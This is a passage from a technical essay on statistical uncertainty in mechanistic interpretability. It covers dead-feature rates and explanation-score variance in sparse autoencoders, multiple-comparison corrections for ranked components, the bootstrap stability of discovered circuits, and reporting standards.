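The share of dead features also falls as the sample grows. In a hypothetical autoencoder with 10,000 features, 9,000 fire at least once per ten thousand tokens, 900 fire once per million and 100 never fire. The expected share with no firings is 9.1% in a sample of 100,000 tokens, 4.3% in a million and 1.0% in 10 million. Small samples overstate the share on average, and an error bar around 9.1% would not correct this bias. The shares for two autoencoders are therefore comparable only when measured on the same number of tokens.

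*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of autoencoders for seven Qwen models, reports that almost all of them have "a negligible number of dead features", but gives no token count. This is easier to assess in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, because the benchmark sets the firing probabilities. The lowest base probability is 5 in 10,000, so at that rate 20,000 samples would contain about ten firings of the rarest feature. The corresponding minimum for a real language model is unknown.

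### Firings that come from a few documents

Tokens are not independent. A feature for chess notation or Welsh may fire many times in one document and never in the next thousand, so the document is a better sampling unit than the token.

Suppose the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the ten firings come from three of them: six in one, three in another and one in the last. If c_d is the number of firings in document d, the relative error is about

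√(sum of c_d²) / (sum of c_d) = √(36 + 9 + 1) / 10 = 68%.

This is more than twice the 32% for independent tokens. The design effect is 4.6, so the ten firings are worth about two independent ones. A symmetric interval would run well below zero, so it's safer to count the documents in which the feature fired. It fired in 3 of 10,000 documents, with an exact interval of 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000.

The 3/N bound weakens too. If a feature never fires in 10,000 documents, we can say with 95% confidence that it fires in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 documents. Converting this to a rate per token requires knowing how often the feature fires in the documents where it fires at all, which can't be estimated from a sample without firings. At five firings per document, the bound is 1.5 per million tokens instead of the 0.3 given by 3/N. At 200 per document, as with a feature that marks a language, it is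 60 per million.

Taking short passages from many documents gives more independent units for the same number of tokens. But features that depend on long contexts may not fire in short passages, so passage length is part of the estimand.

### Averages over the firings only

The mean activation when active is an average over c firings, so its sample size is c, not the total number of tokens. If a feature fires on 10 of 10,000,000 tokens, and those ten firings have a mean activation of 5.0 and an SD of 2.0, the MCSE is 2.0/√10 = 0.63. With the Student's t multiplier for ten values, the 95% interval is 5.0 ± 1.4.

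Grouping the firings by document makes the interval even wider. Suppose the mean activations in the three documents are 6.0 (six firings), 4.0 (three) and 2.0 (one). The overall mean, 5.0, is the ratio of total activation to total firings, so the delta method applies with documents as the unit. For each document, the researcher subtracts 5.0 times the number of firings from the total activation, which leaves 6, −3 and −3. The standard error is √(36 + 9 + 9) / 10 = 0.73, or 0.90 with the small-sample factor of √(3/2). With three documents, the multiplier is 4.30, so the interval is 5.0 ± 3.9.

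The same applies to any statistic computed only where the feature fires, such as the share of firings on nouns or the mean effect of removing the feature. Since c is unknown in advance, a researcher can keep adding documents until a chosen number, say 100, contain a firing. This fixes the approximate precision, but the total number of documents needed is still unknown at the start.

### Maxima and top examples

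A feature's highest activation in a sample can rise but not fall as the sample grows, and how fast it rises depends on the upper tail of the activation distribution. Suppose activations fall off exponentially, becoming about 2.7 times as rare with each additional s units. The expected maximum then rises by 2.3s for every tenfold increase in firings, while its SD stays at about 1.3s regardless of sample size. The same tenfold increase would make an average more than three times as precise. With heavier tails, the maximum grows even faster.

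The bootstrap also fails here. A resample can't contain a value above the observed maximum, and about 63% of resamples contain that maximum, so the percentile interval ends there even though most of the uncertainty lies above it.

Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on the evaluation sample. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a feature as dead when its largest value before thresholding, over the whole evaluation set, stays below the firing threshold. The paper notes that heavy-tailed activations keep alive some features that its formula predicts are dead.

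If a researcher collects ten times as much text from the same source, on average only one of a feature's original top ten examples stays in the top ten. The new examples may still show the same pattern, so a description of the feature can hold even when the list changes. However, the top ten also make up a smaller share of the feature's firings as the text grows, falling from the top 1% of 1,000 firings to the top 0.01% of 100,000.

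This matters when weaker firings have a different meaning. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature that fires when "board" should come next because the current token preceded "board" earlier in the text. Strong activations matched this description closely, but many weak ones did not. Drawing examples at random from fixed percentile ranges of the activations, such as the 50th to 60th, avoids the problem because percentiles converge as the sample grows.

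### The share of interpretable features

Kissane and colleagues provide an early example of confidence intervals for feature quality. Two of them inspected 30 randomly chosen live features per autoencoder, looking at each feature's top 20 examples and a random selection from lower activation ranges. They judged whether each feature had a clear explanation and reported a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that did.

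In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, 18 of 30 features (60%) were interpretable, with an interval of 40.6% to 77.3%. In layer 4, the share was 97% (82.8% to 99.9%). The average over all twelve layers, based on 360 features, was 80%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points calculated from the shares for each layer.

The sampling unit here is the feature, and the intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling 30 features. They do not account for the choice of text or for errors of judgement, which the authors expected in both directions. The percentages also exclude features that did not fire in 100,000 inputs, so a larger sample of inputs would have added rare features to the population.

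### Scores for automatic explanations

Automatic scoring can cover far more features, but each score then depends on the examples and models used to produce it. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much. They scored features from autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. They changed one factor at a time:

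- the corpus (four, from general web text to program code)
- the random draw of examples (five draws, each taking 10 passages from the feature's top 100)
- the model that writes the explanation (two)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)
- the type of autoencoder (three).

The same model, Gemini Flash, scored all the explanations on four metrics. Simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Detection tests whether the scorer can distinguish 10 activating passages from 10 others, where chance performance is 0.5. Fuzzing is a similar test on marked tokens. Purity measures whether the strongest activations belong to passages that express the concept.

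| Model and metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Autoencoder type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
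| Apertus, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and its main text gives somewhat different ones, such as 59% for draw in the first row. The shares in each row add up to about 100% without including differences between features, so 50% doesn't mean half of all variation in scores. Five draws also give only an imprecise estimate of the variance between draws. For normally distributed data, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the published interval of 46% to 54% for the first row's draw share is probably too narrow for a claim about new draws.

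A single feature's simulation score can vary widely between draws. For feature 2208 in Pythia, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.650 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The simulation score ranged from −0.316 to 0.707 for feature 13746 in Pythia and from −0.472 to 0.529 for feature 45056 in Apertus. Both features had detection scores between 0.50 and 0.65.

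Independent random errors from the choice of ten examples can't explain all of these swings. If each feature's error were independent of the others, the errors would mostly cancel in an average over some 240 features, and the averages for the five draws would agree to within a few hundredths, but they differ by more than that.

| Mean simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
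|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

The scores of most features rose or fell together between draws, in the same pattern for both models. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the instability to the passages used for scoring, because the explanations hardly changed. But passages chosen separately for each feature would not produce a common shift, so some element of the procedure must have differed between draws for all features. Four of feature 2208's five scores are within 0.09 of the mean for their draw, so much of its range reflects this shift.

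The shift also lowers the reported ICC, which here measures how much of the variance lies between features. For simulation scores across draws, the ICC was −0.02 for Pythia and −0.05 for Apertus. Removing the common shift, using the published means and SDs, raises these to roughly 0.12 and 0.04. A feature's score in one draw would still barely predict its score in the next. One reason may be the small number of passages. The paper defines simulation by token, but under its published prompt the scorer gives one number per text. A correlation across ten texts has an SD of about 0.33 when there is no true relationship.

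Detection looks steadier partly because its scores differ little between features. Each score comes from yes-or-no answers on 10 activating passages and 10 others, so it moves in steps of 0.05. Across Pythia's features, the SD within each draw was only 0.05 to 0.06. Chance could produce that spread even if every explanation were equally good. For example, a scorer that accepts 22% of the activating passages and none of the others would average 0.61, with an SD of 0.065. The ICC for detection across draws was also low, at 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. More passages per feature would reduce this noise.

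Of the five factors, the draw comes closest to pure sampling noise, and averaging over several draws reduces it. The explainer model and the type of autoencoder are choices, and more text does not remove their effects. The wording is also a choice, although researchers can average over paraphrases. Fuzzing is especially sensitive to wording, and paraphrases account for 57% of the variance in Apertus. Variation between corpora combines the effect of a choice with sampling noise. A feature may behave differently in program code than in an encyclopedia, but each corpus also contributed only one sample of 10,000 sequences. Van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two collections of general web text, and they suspect sampling noise is the cause. A second sample from the same corpus would test this directly.

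They conclude that comparisons of autoencoders across papers are unreliable unless the procedures match, and the table of means supports this. On Pythia, mean simulation scores differed by at most 0.15 between autoencoder types, while changing the draw moved the mean by 0.65. Comparisons within one study can be more reliable. The Pythia and Apertus means differ by no more than 0.07 in each draw, so scoring two autoencoders on the same draws and taking paired differences would probably cancel most of the shift between draws.

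The scored features are also not a random sample of all features. Of the Pythia features tested, 258 had at least one activating example in the main corpus, but only 143 had at least ten. Requiring ten examples therefore removes mostly rare features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a large release of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found that rarer features tend to have slightly better explanation scores, so excluding them could bias the average.

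### Token counts and error bars in recent releases

Papers report token counts more often than error bars. McDougall and colleagues computed firing rates from 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens, and measures of reconstruction quality from 2,048 such sequences, or about 2 million tokens. They plot the distribution of firing rates but give no intervals for individual features. A feature that fires once per million tokens would fire about 51 times in the larger sample, for a relative standard error of 14% if tokens were independent, but only about twice in the smaller one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside a billion tokens to evaluate their autoencoders for Qwen3 models. If a feature never fired in a billion independent tokens, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 3 per billion.

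When benchmark results have error bars, these may measure variation from something other than the choice of text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores on SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, as a mean and SD over five training runs with different random seeds. One accuracy, averaged over 113 classification tasks, is 0.765 ± 0.004. The 0.004 correctly measures how much the score varies with retraining, but not how much it would vary with different tasks or evaluation text.

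*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports automatic explanation scores to three decimals without intervals. In one set of results, an autoencoder trained on a random selection with a budget of 50 million scored 0.673, and the baseline with 500 million scored 0.689. Readers can't tell from the table whether the 0.016 gap would remain with a different sample of examples.

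## Rankings and circuits chosen from noisy scores

Researchers usually score every attention head or every connection in a model and keep those with the largest average scores. This favours components that matter, but also those whose sampling errors happened to be positive. A confidence interval that is correct for a component chosen in advance is therefore wrong for the component at the top of the list.

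### The largest of 10,000 scores

Suppose a researcher scores 10,000 components on 200 independent prompts, and none has any effect. Each average is then pure noise, with an MCSE of 0.078 logits if the SD is again 1.1. About 500 of the ordinary 95% intervals will exclude zero. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, the largest score will typically be about 3.9 standard errors above zero, or 0.30 logits, with an ordinary interval of 0.15 to 0.45. Using more prompts would shrink the largest score, but it would still typically be about 3.9 standard errors above zero.

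The problem remains when some effects are real. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with an SD of 0.078, the same as the MCSE. The estimated scores then have an SD of 0.078 × √2 = 0.11, and the largest of 10,000 will be about 0.42. In this setting,

expected true effect = estimate × (variance of true effects) / (variance of true effects + MCSE²).

Noise makes up half the variance of the scores, so on average the top head's true score is only half its measured score. The best guess for that head is therefore 0.21. The measured 0.42 would be an unbiased estimate if the head had been chosen beforehand.

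### Thresholds for many comparisons

The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Keeping the chance of any false positives among 10,000 components below 5% requires each component to pass a two-sided test at the 0.05/10,000 level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.6. The threshold rises slowly with the number of comparisons, to 4.8 for the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and 5.0 for 80,000 comparisons.

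The same multiplier gives simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of *all* containing their true values. A head with an average of 0.42 would have a simultaneous interval of 0.06 to 0.78, compared with 0.27 to 0.57 if it had been chosen in advance. The guarantee still holds for a component the researcher picks after seeing the results, because it covers every component.

Bonferroni is valid however the scores are correlated, but it can be stricter than necessary because scores from the same prompts tend to rise and fall together. The bootstrap can account for this correlation. In each resample, the researcher computes how many standard errors each component's average has moved from its original value and records only the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 4.6 as the multiplier. If 10,000 correlated scores behaved like 100 independent ones, the multiplier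 would be about 3.5. Neither method is reliable with few prompts or heavy-tailed scores, because both depend on the far tail of the error distribution, where the central limit theorem requires the most prompts to be accurate.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It allows some false positives, as long as they make up no more than a chosen share of the selected components on average. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

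1. Compute a p-value for each of the m components and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05 / m.
3. Select the first k components.

If the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, run at a false discovery rate of 0.05, selects 80 of 10,000 components, the cut-off is a p-value of 0.0004, or about 3.5 standard errors, and up to about four of the 80 are likely to be false positives. A component whose true effect is 4 standard errors would pass that cut-off 68% of the time, but would pass Bonferroni's only 29% of the time. The procedure's limit on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. For arbitrary correlations among 10,000 tests, the researcher has to replace 0.05 with a rate about ten times smaller.

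These corrections all apply to tests of whether an effect is exactly zero. Almost every component in a trained network has some effect, so with enough prompts almost every component would pass such a test. A researcher looking for a circuit can instead test whether each effect exceeds the smallest size of interest, say 0.05 logits.

### Scoring the winners on fresh prompts

The scores of the selected components are still too high on average even if the researcher controls false discoveries. The most direct remedy is to choose components on one set of prompts and measure them on another. The errors in the new set are unrelated to the choice, so the ordinary average is unbiased and the ordinary interval is valid for each component. In the example above, the head that scored 0.42 would average about 0.21 on new prompts. If the researcher reports only the best of the new scores, that score will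 again be biased upward.

A circuit's faithfulness also needs to be measured on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit, since it may perform better on the prompts it was fitted to than on others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted each circuit from 1,050 prompts, chose the pruning threshold using a separate validation set of 225, and measured performance on another 225.

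### Near-ties and the Jaccard index

A ranking can be unstable even when every score is accurate. Suppose two heads have true effects of 0.30 and 0.29, and the difference between them has an SD of 0.7 across prompts. With 200 prompts, the weaker head scores higher 42% of the time. Reducing this to 2% takes about 20,000 prompts, although the heads are so similar that their order hardly matters. If the cut-off for a circuit falls between them, the circuit will contain one head in some samples and the other in the rest.

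Researchers usually use the Jaccard index to measure how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of connections ("edges") in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical circuits. For example, a circuit might have room for 20 edges, with ten strong edges that are always selected and 20 others practically tied for the remaining ten places. Circuits selected from two different samples of prompts will share the ten strong edges and, on average, five of the tied ones. With that overlap, they share 15 of 25 distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.60. Adding prompts would not raise the index until there were enough to separate the tied edges, and if the ties were exact, no number of prompts would be enough.

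The index also depends on circuit size. If two circuits of 100 edges differ by one swapped edge, the index is 99/101, or 0.98. If they have seven edges each, it is 6/8, or 0.75. Chance overlap also raises the index for large circuits. Two random circuits that each contain half of a model's edges have an index of about 0.33.

### Circuits from 100 bootstrap datasets

Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) provide the most detailed measurements of this instability. They studied three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version) on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. In subject–verb agreement, the model has to choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. In Greater-Than, it is given the year an event began and has to complete the end year with a later one.

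They began with individual edges in GPT-2 small, where it was feasible to patch every edge exactly on every input. An edge's effect typically had an SD across inputs of about half its mean. Scores from edge attribution patching (EAP) were noisier, often with an SD larger than their mean.

Méloux and colleagues describe this as a signal-to-noise ratio below 1 and conclude that it is hard to identify stable circuits from a finite sample. But that ratio is for a single input. If an edge's score has an SD equal to its mean, its average over 100 independent prompts would have a standard error of 10% of the mean. Whether the edge stays in the circuit depends on how close that average is to the cut-off.

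To test whole circuits, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task and reran the discovery pipeline on each one, using EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients. They also tried new datasets from the same generators and, except for the agreement task, paraphrased prompts. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. It has no figures for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than.

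| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

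The bootstrap average is 0.56. It falls to 0.50 without GPT-2 small's agreement circuit, which has only one edge and so cannot vary much.

New datasets changed the circuits much less than bootstrap resamples did, which is odd because a resample is supposed to imitate a new dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than its individual edges. However, the circuits also performed very differently in the two sets of experiments. For Llama on IOI, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiments and on 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the experiments probably differed in another way, perhaps in the size or source of the data. The bootstrap column may therefore overstate how much circuits would change with another sample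 of prompts.

Some of the unstable circuits were also poor descriptions of the model. On the agreement task, Llama's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 80% of inputs. The instability of such circuits is weak evidence about whether a faithful circuit would be stable. Several circuits were also very small. With one common setting, the IOI circuit for Llama-Instruct had seven edges, so replacing just one would lower the index to 0.75.

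Changing the method had effects at least as large as changing the data. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-Instruct, seven versions of the pipeline gave circuits of 10 to 33 edges. One version's circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit, yet the output of each differed from the model's on about 20% of inputs. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the inputs with random noise and found that the circuits depended on the strength of the noise. The relative variation in overlap peaked at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

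They recommend that researchers rerun circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap resamples and report the mean Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which only the single-edge circuit meets in their own bootstrap results. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, test alternatives and vary the corrupted input. The index counts all edges equally, so, as they acknowledge, it can miss a stable core surrounded by edges that vary between resamples.

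### Which variance can a better method reduce?

Wu and colleagues tried to find the causes of resampling, rephrasing and sample-wise variance. They traced part of the resampling variance to the way EAP-IG scores an edge. EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from the corrupted version to the ordinary one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies this average by the total change in the edge's activation. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step and adds up the products.

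In a simplified version of their example, an activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The output therefore changes by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is CEAP's score. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 2/3, by the activation's total change, 5/3, which gives 10/9. If another edge really contributes 1, EAP-IG ranks the two in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that when contributions simply add up, CEAP always ranks them correctly, while EAP-IG may not.

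The theorem concerns the ranking on one input and does not imply that CEAP's averages vary less between samples. The evidence for that comes from experiments on three tasks and four models. For each task, the experiments compared the circuits found from four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, treating each template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's but were not consistently more faithful. Four circuits give six pairs, but the pairs reuse the same circuits, so the spread of the six Jaccard values is a poor guide to the uncertainty in their average.

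Variance from rephrasing prompts has a different source. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in several templates. On the agreement task in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Because circuits within a group did overlap, noise in the scores can't be the main reason for the near-zero overlap between groups.

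This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts, and they didn't paraphrase the agreement task, where the two groups are very clear.

Wu and colleagues also give an example in which the difference affects behaviour. The circuits for two agreement prompts had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. On one of these prompts, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07, but the other prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22. They conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. Training models with most weights set to zero did not solve the problem, since these models also used different circuits for different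 templates.

Wu and colleagues consider differences in a circuit's faithfulness between prompts, which they call sample-wise variance, to be largely benign. They measure a circuit's error as a fraction of the full model's effect on the same prompt. On one prompt, this fraction was 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit but about 80 with a larger one. Such extreme values came mainly from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, which is the usual problem with per-prompt ratios. The error before division tended to be smaller on those prompts.

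They also explain why a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total on those prompts. As the model's effect grows, the most important edges contribute much more and the minor ones only slightly more, so the minor edges outside the circuit make up a larger share when the effect is small. This accounts for the extreme scores, but moderate differences between prompts can still reveal a real weakness, such as the IOI circuit's dependence on name order.

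### When different circuits perform alike

Researchers often take low overlap between two circuits as evidence that they represent different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the word that originally followed them. They built four versions of the task from rarer or more common words, plus a control version with words drawn according to their natural frequency. Three independent draws of each version, across five Pythia models, gave 75 circuits.

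In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the mean Jaccard index was 0.385 between circuits from different draws of the same version and 0.366 between circuits from different versions. The gap between the two figures measures the effect of word frequency, while the low overlap in both comes mostly from rerunning the extraction on another draw. A study with one circuit per version would have found an overlap of 0.366 and might have attributed all of the difference between the circuits to word frequency.

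The circuits from different draws performed almost identically. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another draw of the same version, its accuracy was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own draw, depending on the model. Edges found in all five versions were much more stable than the others, with 57% to 82% of them appearing in all three draws, compared with 1% to 2% of the edges found in only one version. In the four larger models, keeping only the edges found in at least three of the five versions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

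Performance was less similar across word frequencies. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Since equally accurate circuits may compute the answer differently, the team also replaced internal activations for rare words with those for common words and vice versa. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

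In other cases, circuits for the same task are not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested, for 136 pairs of task variants, whether each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, transfer worked in only one direction. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. The index is therefore a weak predictor of whether two circuits can replace each other, and researchers have to test transfer directly.

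### Variation from the analyst's choices

Circuits can also change with the pruning thresholds, even when the prompts stay the same. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, takes one graph of connections between features, computed for a single prompt, and prunes it with several combinations of thresholds. An edge's score is the share of combinations in which it survives. Edges that survive in every combination form the core, those that survive in at least half are "contingent", and the rest are labelled noise.

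This frequency measures sensitivity to the pruning thresholds rather than sampling uncertainty, since an edge that survives every threshold for one prompt may be missing from the graph for the next. Strong edges also survive more thresholds almost by construction. In one analysis with 25 threshold combinations, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times as much influence on average as those that survived only one. The method adapts stability selection, which repeatedly subsamples the data and can limit false discoveries under certain assumptions. Parekh notes that a fixed set of thresholds does not meet those assumptions, so the adapted method does not guarantee a limit on false discoveries.

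Even the order in which software lists attention heads can affect how similar two circuits appear. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict steps in logical proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads from a dense model with the ten from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero, and the Jaccard index was 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by list order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same.

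An overlap needs a random baseline. For groups of connections, the overlap index between the two models was 0.163, and random selection weighted by the groups' scores gave 0.155. Repeated extractions from one model had an index of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size had 0.75 to 0.77, so the high index alone is not evidence of stability.

A model can also have several distinct circuits that are each faithful to it on the same task. Sheng and Fu cite work, apparently *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), that found such circuits by penalising overlap during the search. More data would not settle which one an analyst should prefer.

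### Bootstrapping the whole pipeline

Selection can magnify small errors, so an error bar on each score is not enough to show how stable a circuit is. The researcher also has to repeat the selection.

1. **Set aside fresh prompts.** The split should follow the sampling unit, and nobody should use these prompts to choose components or settings.
2. **Fix the pipeline.** This includes the scoring method, the circuit size or threshold, and the rule for breaking ties. Ties should be broken at random.
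3. **Resample the remaining prompts by sampling unit.** A hundred resamples are enough to estimate each selection frequency to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error).
4. **Repeat every step that uses the data.** If the original analysis tuned a threshold, each resample has to tune it again. Where the pipeline splits the data internally, all copies of a prompt must go into the same part.
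5. **Record how often each component is selected.** The average Jaccard index is a useful summary, next to the index for random circuits of the same size.
6. **Test on the fresh prompts.** The researcher measures the chosen circuit, the circuits from a few resamples, and a smaller circuit made of the most frequently selected components.

Resampling adds little computation for attribution patching if the researcher has saved every edge's score on every prompt, because each resample only requires recomputing the averages and repeating the selection. Methods that search for a circuit by repeated patching require much more computation. The extraction pipeline that produced the 75 circuits in Makou and colleagues' study took about 736 GPU-hours, so a study of that kind may have to use only a few independent draws.

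Selection frequencies are easy to misread because each resample adds noise to an already noisy sample. Assuming normally distributed errors, the table shows how often a component passes a fixed cut-off, depending on how far its true score is above that cut-off.

| True score above the cut-off | Selected in fresh samples | Selected in bootstrap resamples, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard errors | 50% | 50% |
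| 1 | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | 98% | 92% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% |

The bootstrap therefore makes clearly important components look somewhat less stable than they are, but it can make a component that ranked high by chance look more stable than it is. Suppose the researcher keeps the top ten of 10,000 components, none of which has any effect. Each component has a 0.1% chance of making the top ten in a fresh sample. But the one that ranked first in the original sample will make the top ten in about 30% of bootstrap resamples, because every resample is drawn from the same prompts that gave it a high score by chance. In this procedure, only fresh prompts remove that advantage.

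A selection frequency is also not the probability that a component belongs to the circuit. With enough prompts, two components with nearly equal effects will have selection frequencies of 100% and 0% if the cut-off falls between them.

Once a circuit is fixed, researchers can test it formally on the fresh prompts. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests for three properties of an ideal circuit. The circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores it. Removing the circuit should leave the rest of the model with no information about the task. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary edges, which they tested one edge at a time with a Bonferroni correction. Two circuits that researchers had built into artificial models passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models,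 one passed two tests, one passed one, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none.

A circuit passes these tests when the data fail to reject the ideal property, so a small sample makes passing easier. The tests also take the circuit as given, so they can show that it lacks the property but not whether another sample of prompts would have produced a different circuit.

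## What a paper should report, and what current papers do report

A reader who sees "0.42 ± 0.08 (n = 200)" cannot tell that the 200 prompts came from ten templates, or that an interval based on those templates almost reaches zero, unless the paper adds a sentence saying so.

### A model sentence

An author could report the grouped patching example like this:

> We patched the head on 200 prompts, made by filling each of ten task templates with its own twenty names. Patching changed the logit difference by 0.42 on average (SD across prompts 1.1). To generalize to new templates of this kind, we computed the Monte Carlo standard error (0.17) and 95% interval (0.03 to 0.81) from the ten template averages. The interval's half-width is 0.39, which is larger than our target of 0.15. The 200 effects are in the code repository.

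The target is invented, like the rest of the example. Reaching it would take slightly more than fifty templates with twenty names each.

### What readers lose without each item

The sentence that reports a result averaged over prompts should include the prompt population, the numbers of prompts and independent units, the aggregate, the spread across prompts, an interval and its basis, a check against a tolerance, and where to find the raw values.

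The population determines which new prompts the result should hold for, and a reader can't work it out from the other figures. Ostrow and colleagues describe one of their populations well enough for someone else to sample from it. To compare individual Jacobians with their average, they took six texts at random from each of 16 public datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, program code, poems and recipes. They drew only from the first 200 training examples of each dataset, discarded texts shorter than 400 characters, and cut the rest to 57 tokens. A reader can tell from this description that the result does not cover long contexts and might not hold for a dataset whose later examples differ from the first 200.

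That analysis produced 768 Jacobians per model because Ostrow and colleagues measured eight positions in each of the 96 texts. A reader who knew only the total might divide the SD by √768. In the worst case, where all positions in a text give the same result, that standard error would be 2.8 times too small. For a claim about new kinds of text, the units are the 16 datasets, and the standard error could be 6.9 times too small. Readers need both the total and the number of units to work out how far off the standard error could be.

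The choice of aggregate matters most when a few cases are extreme. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) tested Jacobian lenses on 371 items in six suites and recorded how highly the lens ranked a concept the model had to work out as an intermediate step. For OLMo-2 7B, the median rank over all items is 14, but the average of the six suite medians is about 267 because one suite has a median of 1,537.5. The paper uses the pooled median in some tables and the average of medians in others, and labels each. Without those labels, a reader could mistake the difference for an error.

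Readers can use the spread across prompts to judge whether the effect on a typical prompt resembles the average, and to plan a follow-up study. Yes-or-no outcomes don't need a separate figure for spread, since the rate and the number of items determine it. In OLMo-2 7B, the lens placed the concept in its top ten on 44% of 25 arithmetic items, so readers can compute a Wilson interval of 27% to 63%, assuming the items are independent. The median rank on the same items was 11, but readers can't calculate its error from the published figures, because the error depends on how the individual ranks were spread around 11.

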